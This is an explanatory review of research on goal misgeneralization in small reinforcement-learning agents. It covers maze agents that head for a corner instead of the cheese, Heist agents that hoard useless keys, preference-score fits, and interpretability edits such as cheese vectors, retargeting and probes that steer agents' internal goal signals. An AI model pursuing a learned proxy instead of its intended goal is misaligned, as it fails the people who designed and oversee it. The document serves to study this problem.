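Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which both objects stay visible. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, the objects have pure colours, and reaching either one ends the episode. Training takes about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents, mostly in batches of 100 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

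Each agent was tested on 1,000 new levels. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one moving at random. An agent heading for a visible line also stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so choosing an object in 80 per cent of levels counts as a full preference.

Most agents trained on the yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. A preference for yellow doesn't explain the different results for red and green lines, since neither line is yellow.

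The explanation lies in how the picture reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue *colour channels*, which are inputs and not to be confused with the channels of activations inside the network. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. A network can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel or the green one, and both earn the same reward. On a black background, this choice determines what it can see in the test:

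| Where the network looks for the line | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red channel | both visible, and the line has the familiar shape | only the gem visible |
| Green channel | only the gem visible | both visible, and the line has the familiar shape |

An agent that appears to prefer yellow to red may simply not detect the red line. The same agent may appear to prefer shape to colour when the line is green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect the red line fared worse than the green one because the game's background textures are unevenly spread across the colour channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar.

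These agents also allowed a more direct test. If the colour channel matters, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it must have been responding to shape as well.

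Another batch fits the account badly. These 100 agents trained on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red channel. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, they should have favoured the line for its shape. Instead they split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain why. Some of the agents may have avoided the yellow line because it contains green. The rewarded object contained no green in training, so the network had not been taught to approach green, and agents from this batch seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, perhaps treating them as walls.

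The largest batch was 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The gem matched the training goal's colour exactly and the yellow line matched its shape, so agents do not generally favour colour over shape, even in this maze. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour. A study with ten seeds would have about a 2 per cent chance of including a one-in-512 agent.

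### Keys and chests

In the mazes with lines and gems, the test objects merely look like the rewarded one, whereas in Barnett's game the agent needs keys to get reward. Langosco and colleagues built this game by adapting the Procgen game Heist. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

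In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the picture.

The agent seems attracted to anything in the picture that resembles a key. If it wanted keys for opening chests, it would have no reason to chase the ones in its inventory. Training probably did little to correct this, because chests were plentiful and the agent would seldom have held a key for long.

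jbkjr and Langosco summarize the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The commenter adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. That would make collecting keys one stage in a sequence, as it is for the network in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which always meets its keys in the same order. The two descriptions differ in what the agent does once it has all the keys and hasn't got stuck. They also differ in how much the habit costs. If the agent does go on to open every chest, a 40-step detour for spare keys reduces the discounted value of the next chest by only about 4 per cent, at the training discount of 0.999 per step.

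Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built a newer version of the task, note that an agent interested only in chests may sensibly collect several keys in one detour if this gets it to later chests sooner. They therefore found the proxy hard to define, and describe it as a reward split between keys and chests, where a larger share for keys justifies longer detours. Their test levels have about 10 keys and 3 chests, so about seven of the keys have no use.

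The newer version also shows that the over-collecting does not depend on confusing the inventory with the maze. It marks the keys the agent holds on a separate input grid, yet ordinary training still produced agents that prioritized keys until about 10 per cent of training levels had more keys than chests. The agents kept seeking an object that had been useful throughout most of training even after it stopped being useful, as with the shields in the gridworld of Shah and colleagues.

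### Choices among 276 pairs of objects

A single choice between a gem and a line gives little evidence of how an agent would choose among other objects, so Brown and Young tested a much wider range. Their objects combine a colour (red, blue or black) with a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, in 8-by-8 mazes with a single object at a random position. They then retrained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red and black objects, for a total of 12 + 96 = 108 agents.

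For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then asked whether a single score for each object could summarize an agent's choices. They used Elo scores, familiar from chess, in which the probability of choosing object A over object B is

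$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

An object that leads another by 200 points has a 76 per cent chance of being chosen over it. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the agent must choose A over C about 91 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the more frequently chosen object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the two objects were less than 10 percentage points apart. This figure covers 298 agents, made up of the original 108 and 190 others whose training included an unrewarded distractor object. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward depended only on reaching the current goal.

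On average across the agents trained on a single object, shape influenced choices more strongly than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

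Agents also kept their early preferences when retraining added new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

### Predicting preferences from training history

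Brown and Young also built a model, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts these preferences from the list of training goals alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ of ones and zeros marking its colour and shape. Its value *v*, and the probability *p* that the agent goes to it when the alternative is reaching nothing, are

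$$v = \phi\cdot Sw,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The table *S* determines how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others. For each training stage, the model adjusts *w* to increase

$$J = p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

for that stage's goal. The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards uncertainty, which keeps *p* below 1. *J* stops increasing when *v* = 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this happens at a value of 1.43, where the agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time.

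If training runs until that point, it changes the value of feature *j* by

$$\Delta v_j=\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\Big)\frac{(K\phi_g)_j}{\phi_g\cdot K\phi_g},\qquad K=SS^{\top}$$

where *g* is the current goal and *v*<sub>g</sub> its value at the start of the stage. The bracket is the shortfall that training has to make up, and the fraction divides it among the features.

In a simplified example, an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, with all values starting at zero (the fitted starting point is slightly negative). After the first stage, red is worth 0.80, diamond 0.63 and cross −0.20. The red cross is therefore already worth 0.60, which is 0.83 short of its target. In Brown and Young's fitted table, about 33 per cent of this shortfall goes to red and 67 per cent to cross, which raises red by 0.27 and cross by 0.56.

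| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| Cross | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Diamond | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The cross ends up with little more than a third of the value it would have had without the first stage, because red already accounted for much of the reward. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value, since the second stage creates no pressure to reduce it. Brown and Young's actual agent with this training history likewise valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

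The full model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choice frequencies, is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming all outcomes are equally likely. A version given only the most recent goal has an error of 0.204, so the earlier goal matters. A version given both goals but not their order has an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order had a visible effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation.

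The model also predicted agents unlike those it was fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training goal, its error on agents with two was 0.185, about half the error from equal guessing. This result supports the account of how preferences form more strongly than a close fit to the agents used to fit the model would.

### Why colour won in one study and shape in another

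Object size is probably part of the answer. In the largest mazes Langosco and colleagues used, each square is only two or three pixels wide after the image is shrunk, and a visible gem or line may consist of one to four coloured pixels, which show its colour but hardly any shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, each square is 16 pixels wide, so a cross and a ring look quite different in the network's input.

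Size alone can't explain the difference, because the objects in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze were also large enough to have a clear shape, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The colour channels may explain it. Changing the line from yellow to red removes it from the green channel, which a network may have used to detect it. If the floor in Brown and Young's mazes is light, their red, blue and black objects all appear as dark shapes in the green channel, so a network relying on that channel can still find a cross when its colour changes.

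The choice of shapes also matters. Brown and Young's average includes crosses, which had an unusually strong effect, but their agent trained on a red diamond favoured colour, as did the 2021 agent trained on a yellow gem. The agreement between these two agents may be a coincidence, since Brown and Young trained only one seed for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different seed can reverse a preference. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of features serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds, which is reasonable for the averages but not for individual agents.

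Brown and Young relate their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, favour shape over colour. But all three studies used convolutional networks, so this preference alone can't explain why their results differ. The network designs also differed, and no experiment has changed object size, colours and network one at a time. Which features are easy to learn also depends on how the designer encodes the picture, as in the dish experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

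### Do coherent choices show a goal?

Brown and Young treat consistent preferences as evidence that their agents have something like values. This is a natural reading, since economists and decision theorists also infer what people want from consistent choices. The consistency rules out some alternatives. If an agent behaved erratically around unfamiliar objects, or if its liking for an object depended heavily on what else was on offer, its scores would not predict its other choices.

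But a simple set of feature detectors would pass the same test. Suppose a network adds 0.97 to an object's score if it is a cross and 0.47 if it is red, and the agent tends to go to the object with the highest total. Because each object has a single score, the agent's choices are bound to be consistent, even if it has no idea of the object as something to obtain.

In Brown and Young's figures, the best possible model that gives each agent a separate score for every object has an error of 0.092, and the best model that only adds up scores for colours and shapes has an error of 0.125. Measured from equal guessing, adding up feature scores therefore achieves about 88 per cent of the improvement possible with separate object scores. Weighted feature detectors would produce most of the coherence, but so would a goal defined by colour and shape.

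The test also hides much of what made the cheese-maze agent interesting, because it averages each frequency over 100 mazes with the objects at random distances. An agent that always took the nearer object would choose each one about half the time, and the accuracy figure would exclude its pairs as near-ties. An agent that preferred crosses unless a ring was much closer would get a moderately higher score for crosses and appear perfectly coherent. High accuracy is therefore compatible with context-dependent drives, as long as the context varies at random.

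These mazes also don't require much planning. In Brown and Young's mazes, about one square in five is a wall, so the route to an object is often nearly direct. The agents still have to get around walls, which takes more than turning towards a patch of colour, but an agent could use that skill whether it is attracted to features or pursuing a goal.

Changing an object's usefulness without changing its appearance would be more informative than testing more pairs. The keys in the inventory come close to such a test, because they look like keys but the agent already has them, and it sometimes went after them anyway. Varying the distance to each object would also help. If an agent chose a ring over a cross only when the ring was closer by a consistent margin in steps, a fixed value for each object would explain its choices well. If the margin changed with how the objects lined up in the image,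 that would favour an explanation based on competing responses to what the agent sees.

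## What was found inside the maze networks

The 5×5 agent's choices suggest several competing tendencies, but some agents with a single fixed set of values would choose much the same way. Mini and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for the place where it registers the cheese, changed the numbers there and watched where the mouse went.

### Eleven channels out of 128

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, arranged in three blocks of five. Each block halves the width and height of its input, so the 64-by-64 picture becomes 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. After the last block, layers that can combine information from the whole picture produce the actor's and critic's outputs.

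The team worked with the network's activations about halfway through, after the eighth convolutional layer. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations per image. Each grid cell corresponds to a patch of the maze about one and a half squares wide.

While looking through these channels, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. He set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes, and the mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese, with no other visible change. The team then moved the cheese around and picked out by eye eleven channels whose positive values moved with it.

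These channels come too early in the network to contain a finished decision, at least in large mazes. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of a grid, so the values around a cheese at the bottom left of a large maze can't yet depend on the walls at the top right. If the network compares the route to the cheese with the route to the corner, it must do so in later layers.

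### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, such as the layout of nearby walls. To test this, the team used *resampling*, which replaces some of the activations from one maze with those from another. They ran the network on maze B and stored the eleven channels' values. Then they ran it on maze A, replaced those channels' values with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

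If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place in maze B, the mouse in maze A should act as if its own cheese were in that place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched.

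The 11 per cent means that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's location, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge. The 40 per cent is harder to judge, because even a perfect swap would not change every decision. The new location may be on the same branch as the old one, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore real cheese there. The 40 per cent should therefore be compared with how often the most likely action changes when an experimenter moves the actual cheese to the new location.

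The team also measured how much the swaps changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, and did the same for eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But Turner expected a bigger contrast, and the 0.88 per cent figure counts somewhat against the hypothesis that these channels carry only the location. This may be partly because the team had picked unusually influential channels. The averages also include many corridor squares with only one sensible way to go, so a complete reversal at one fork hardly affects them. The figures from the decision squares are more informative about the agent's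 choices.

In individual examples, when the swapped-in activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it usually went to the top right corner instead. Neither measure captures this pattern. The mouse therefore treats cheese represented only in these channels much like real cheese, ignoring it when it is far from that corner. This makes it less likely that the agent ignores distant cheese simply because its early layers fail to detect it, since the experimenters supplied the signal themselves.

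### Moving the mouse with one number

The team then wrote a false cheese location into the network by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, in the cell that matched a chosen part of the maze. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen region, and in some mazes it ignored the real cheese. Mini and colleagues call this *retargeting*.

Retargeting works reliably towards the upper right and less well elsewhere. The team found that success falls as the target gets more steps away from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top right corner. A reader asked how often editing about eleven activations could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes. A team member guessed about half the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, without having calculated the rates.

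To measure the effect over whole mazes, the team removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated a score for the direct path to it. If the path has *t* steps and the agent takes the correct step *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the score is the geometric mean

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} p_i\Big)^{1/t}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than either edit.

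The scores are useful for comparing edits, but they are not the probability that the mouse reaches the target. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes 19 of them correctly with probability 0.95 each but turns the right way at the one fork with probability 0.01. It would follow the whole path about 0.4 per cent of the time, yet the score would be 0.76 because the other 19 steps are easy. An average score of 0.695 is therefore possible even if the mouse almost never reaches many of the targets.

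Mini and colleagues infer from the advantage of real cheese that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits, which they did not find. All information from the picture passes through this layer, so the missing part must be among its 32,768 activations. It could be in other channels, as they suggest. It could also be in the eleven channels they did find, because real cheese activates many cells at different strengths, and one large number in each channel only crudely imitates that pattern.

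The edits raised the score for squares at every distance from the path to the corner, including those where the mouse still seldom went. This would happen if the false cheese added a pull to an existing tendency that is often stronger. An agent that compares fixed values for two destinations could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish between context-dependent drives and a single trade-off.

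### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first successful edit, made before they had identified any channels, used a *cheese vector*. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, one with the cheese and one without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this same vector of 32,768 numbers from the network's activations at every later step, wherever the mouse was.

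Their illustration uses a network with only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). On the starting square, subtracting this vector necessarily turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2), so the network responds exactly as if there were no cheese. But suppose the mouse moves and the activations become (4, 3), when they would have been (3, 2.5) without the cheese. Subtracting the original vector now gives (3, 2), which is close to the cheese-free values but not equal to them. Experiments are needed to show whether the rest of the network responds to both in the same way.

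In a test of 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse generally headed for the top right region instead. Using random numbers of similar size instead of the vector made the mouse's movements incoherent, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

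Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector only hides the cheese, by cancelling the network's response to it in one part of the picture. This would explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese. It also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in a similar place. The team confirmed this. A vector from one maze did nothing in a second maze with its cheese elsewhere, but it worked in a third with the cheese at the same coordinates. Vectors often transferred when the two cheese locations were within about two squares of each other. Most of what the vector removes is in the cells around the original cheese, where a maze with its cheese elsewhere has no cheese signal to cancel.

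As a direct check, the team compared subtracting the vector with deleting the cheese from the image. The agent behaved identically in both cases in many mazes, but differently in a few. Subtracting the vector is therefore a good but imperfect approximation of removing the cheese.

Turner later tried the technique on the other agents in Langosco and colleagues' series. It worked for nearly all of those that go out of their way for cheese, although the agent trained with a 2×2 block approached cheese so rarely that the result was ambiguous. Subtracting the vector made the agent trained with a 14×14 block weakly avoid the cheese, whereas hiding the cheese should only make an agent ignore it. Turner suggested that a smaller multiple of the vector might have been right for that agent. The fixed-corner agent already ignores cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove.

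### A vector for the corner

If the network had a separate drive towards the corner, an experimenter might be able to strengthen it without affecting the response to cheese. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the corner of the picture. Turner used this to make a *top-right vector*. He opened a corridor to the extreme top right of a maze, ran the network on both versions, and took the difference in activations at the same layer as before.

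Adding this vector had a clear effect in several mazes. In one, the agent had been stopping at a dead end well below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up. Adding half the vector had a weak effect, and adding five times the vector had little more effect than adding it once. At twenty times, the agent's action probabilities broke down and it began to favour moving down or left. In small mazes, the vector often had no effect.

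Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Turner had no explanation for this, but adding the cheese vector failed in a similar way. The original maze has no corridor to the extreme top right, so there may be nothing for the subtraction to cancel.

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the effects were roughly additive. This is the best evidence from these edits for separate influences on the mouse's movements. If the network had stored a single destination, one edit would more likely have overwritten the other. The tendency to go to the corner also doesn't depend on the cheese being there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), another study of a network trained on mazes, reports that the agent consistently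 moved towards the top right even without an explicit goal.

It is less clear that the top-right vector changes a drive. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. But the vector comes from a change to the walls, so it may make the network respond as if there were an open corridor in a certain part of the picture. One of Turner's transfer tests favours this simpler account. A vector taken from a tiny maze and added in a much larger one drew the mouse to the centre of the larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so the top right corner of a tiny maze is near the picture's centre. If the vector had raised the priority of the maze's corner, the mouse should have gone to the larger maze's own corner, so the vector seems instead to have marked a location in the picture.

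A single transfer between two mazes isn't conclusive, and a vector from a larger maze did send the mouse to the corner of another maze. In another case, the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. Together, the tests show that something other than cheese attracts the mouse and that experimenters can strengthen this attraction. They don't show whether the network represents the corner as a destination.

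### From locations to moves

The eleven channels register where the cheese is, but the network must convert that location into a direction to move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where this conversion is much further along. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began upwards in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. When its total activation was high, the way to the cheese was usually up. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right.

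The author then selected 25-by-25 mazes in which the total for channel 73 was above 30 with the mouse at the decision square. The mouse's most likely move was to the right in 98 per cent of them, whether the cheese was inside or outside the training block. The route to the cheese was also to the right in 98 per cent of the mazes with the cheese inside the block, but in only 33 per cent of those with it outside. In the other 67 per cent, the right-hand branch led to the corner. The author cautions that the forks were nearer the cheese in the mazes with the cheese inside the block, which exaggerates the contrast.

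At this stage, the network no longer fully separates the cheese from the corner. The same channel correlates with a move to the right whether the cheese or the corner lies in that direction. The author hypothesizes that many components each favour a particular move, some because of the cheese and others because of the corner, and that the final layers add up their contributions. That would be a mechanism for context-dependent drives. But a channel that agrees with the mouse's move 98 per cent of the time might also just reflect a choice that earlier layers have already made, by whatever method.

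Setting channel 121 to zero changed the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner, it raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. The mouse newly found the cheese in 157 mazes and no longer found it in 35. The mouse starts at the bottom left of these mazes and seldom needs to go up, so weakening any upward push should help. The result therefore doesn't show that the push came from a drive to reach the top right corner. In another maze, setting 16 important channels to zero changed the mouse's action probabilities a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

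Nobody has explained in detail how the network turns locations into moves between its eighth and fifteenth layers. The team wrote in 2023 that they did not yet understand how later layers use the cheese-tracking channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a paper on planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, counts the maze study among those that identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it learned.

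### Belief or motivation

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of the original post asked why the channel wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of its location. On this view, retargeting deceives the agent about where the cheese is without changing its goals.

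Turner replied that an intervention changes the agent's cheese-seeking motivation if it changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is. He used "motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target that follows the cheese if there is any. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that don't look motivational by themselves, so a component that only registers a location can still be part of a motivation.

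The reader accepted this last point but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a more capable agent with complicated plans, a false belief could lead to all sorts of behaviour, whereas a change to its values might reliably produce the kind of behaviour an experimenter wants. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give reliable control of such an agent. He was more interested in how motivations are structured and how training produces them.

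This part of the disagreement is largely about the definition of motivation. Under Turner's definition, channel 55 would be part of the motivation even in an agent that stored a complete map of the maze separately from a list of values, because the map would still help determine where the agent went. His definition is consistent, but it means successful retargeting can't count as evidence against the reader's view.

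Turner's later comparison with people has the same ambiguity. He imagined recording a person's brain activity while they watched television with and without the smell of a doughnut, then adding the difference to their brain activity while they were at work. He expected the person would then want to eat more doughnuts. If so, the reason might only be that the added activity made them smell one.

Grietzer replied on empirical grounds that although several channels contain the cheese's location, they seem to start computations that encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Each channel would then trigger its own conditional form of cheese-seeking. If the channels simply recorded the cheese's location for the whole network to use, they would not need to differ in this way.

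The published edits only partly support Grietzer's account. Changing an activation in channel 88 had almost the same effect as changing one in channel 55, which looks like duplication. Channel 42 differed in that its effect was confined to certain parts of the maze, and a separate analysis suggested that later layers use it differently from channel 55. But these differences could also arise if the network had several imperfect cheese detectors, each more reliable in some regions than in others, and combined them into one estimate of the cheese's location. For Grietzer's account to hold, the channels must differ in how they make the mouse respond to cheese in a given place, not just in how well they detect it.

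### An experiment to separate them

It may be impossible to tell by editing channel 55 whether it signals "the cheese is here" or "go here" in the 5×5 agent. During training, the agent had no use for the cheese's location other than going there, so either signal would have the same effect on its moves.

The remedy is to train a new mouse that sometimes needs to avoid the cheese. Suppose the maze has a green or a red floor and contains both a cheese and an exit. On a green floor, reaching the cheese earns 10 points and reaching the exit earns none. On a red floor, reaching the exit earns 10 points and reaching the cheese loses 10. The mazes have loops, so the mouse can go around a cheese that lies on the shortest route to the exit. To do well, the mouse has to notice where the cheese is on both floors but approach it only on green.

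An experimenter could then look for channels that track the cheese and test them in two ways.

| Test | If the channel holds a belief | If the channel holds a motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the floor from green to red and leave the cheese in place | activations stay much the same | activations weaken or change sign |
| On a red floor, write a false cheese location onto the route to the exit | the mouse goes around it | the mouse goes to it |

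The result would apply to the new mouse but not necessarily to the old one, because training on two floors might itself teach a network to separate locations from values. It would still show whether a small convolutional network of this kind can separate the two and, if so, whether retargeting changes values.

Experimenters would also need to find the signal for which goal is active. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict a chosen property. The plan was to fit probes for several candidate goals and then push the agent's activations in the directions the probes found. In the two-floor maze, a probe that predicted "approach" or "avoid" would need this test, because it might only be detecting the floor's colour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of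 Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, likewise combine behavioural tests with analysis of internal representations, but for a language model moving through a grid. They note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

A reader of the original maze post suggested repeating the cheese subtraction at every layer, which needs no new training. In layers that still process what is in the picture, the subtraction should act like erasing the cheese. The layer where it stops working would be where the agent has begun to plan its moves. However, channel 121 has high values only around the mouse's location. A vector computed with the mouse on its starting square would probably fail in that channel's layer just because the mouse had moved, so the experimenter would have to compute a new vector for each position and test it across different mazes.

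### A network with four targets

A network trained on the Procgen game Heist has several kinds of object to find, unlike the maze mouse, which seeks only cheese and so doesn't need to represent which object it is after. A master's student at the University of Cape Town analysed the Heist network in a thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock, and a summary was online by April 2026. In this version of the game, the agent collects up to three keys, first blue, then green, then red, and each opens a lock on the way to a gem. The network is smaller than the cheese-maze one, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, and it trained for about 800 million steps.

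The student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and placed a key or the gem in each of the four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Other agents similarly kept gathering spare keys and useless shields.

The student looked for channels specific to one object, such as a blue key or a green key, because the maze study suggested they might exist. The student recorded the network's activations along one route through a T-shaped maze, swapping the object at the end at each step. Mostly the same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations differed in overall level but rose and fell together along the route, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers. The network seems to distinguish its targets by how strongly these shared channels respond.

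The cheese-maze network may have dedicated channels because it had only one target. But the Heist network is also much smaller, with 32 channels in the layer the student studied most, so it may share channels because it has too few to dedicate. Training the larger network on Heist would help separate these explanations.

If the level of activation indicates the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change where the agent goes. The student tested this in the cross-shaped maze.

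| Layer | Number added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| Late convolutional layer | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| Late convolutional layer | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| Late convolutional layer | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
| Second-stage layer | +0.30 | red key, 75% |

The agent could still find its way around the maze. The best offset in the first layer sent it to the gem half the time. Steering vectors like those used on the cheese-maze agent worked much less well here.

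The student suggests that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent has yet to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and green is next. This explains the switch to green well, but not the switch to red when the number is negative. Changing the number also doesn't move the agent through the targets in a consistent order, since red required a negative number in one layer and a positive one in another. The student calls the method somewhat unprincipled because there is no way to know beforehand which number will lead to which object.

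Negative activations appear to serve different functions in the two networks. In the cheese maze, replacing all the negative values in channel 55 with a constant had little effect on retargeting. In Heist, when the student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. The edit therefore changes which places the agent will visit, but it does not show that the network stores a preference among objects.

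Linear probes came closer to finding a signal for the current target. They identified the target with 99.3 per cent accuracy from the activations of one convolutional layer, while information about which direction to move was most accessible in later layers. This is consistent with a network that first selects a target and then computes how to reach it. But in ordinary Heist levels the current target follows from which keys are left, so a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting whether the blue key is still present. Showing that the probe had found the agent's target would require cases where the same objects are present but the agent goes to different ones. The 7 per cent of runs in the cross-shaped maze where the agent did not go to the blue key first might provide such cases.

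The student also cautions that an edit can reliably redirect an agent without using the mechanism that normally selects its target. Adding a constant to a whole layer may only imitate a different stage of the game. Most successful edits to single locations needed values above the 99.9th percentile of those channels' normal range. Setting a region to zero is better evidence, because the channels ordinarily take that value.

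The same caution applies to the cheese maze, where the team chose the value of +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. It is less of a concern for resampling, because every number the team swapped in came from the network's response to a real maze, even if the combination was new. The difference between 40 and 11 per cent is less striking than a mouse that follows a single edited number, but it is better evidence of how the network normally uses the cheese's location.

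## When going to a place counts as having a goal

The edits show that the maze network uses a signal for the cheese's location. Researchers disagree about whether such a network has a goal because they define "goal" differently. Some say it has one if assuming a goal predicts its behaviour. Others also consider how the network chooses its moves, or what the agent does when reaching the place brings a penalty or no longer serves a purpose. These criteria can give different answers for the CoinRun agent and the mouse.

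### Judging by behaviour alone

The 2021 write-up had the weakest requirement for having a goal. jbkjr and Langosco relied on the intentional stance because people already reason about other systems this way, and they left a formal definition to later work. On this view, "it is trying to get to the end of the level" describes a goal because it predicts most of what the CoinRun agent does in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that heading for a tall wall that faces left would explain the same runs, but for their purposes they needed only one plausible proxy that fitted.

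Shah and colleagues give a more exact definition. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task well there with only a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

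The capability requirement excludes agents that could not fetch the object even if that were their goal. The CoinRun agent probably meets it, since Armstrong and colleagues' better ACE agent needed comparatively little extra training to collect more of the moved coins. Testing the fixed-corner mouse would require retraining it briefly with moved cheese and comparing it with a new network.

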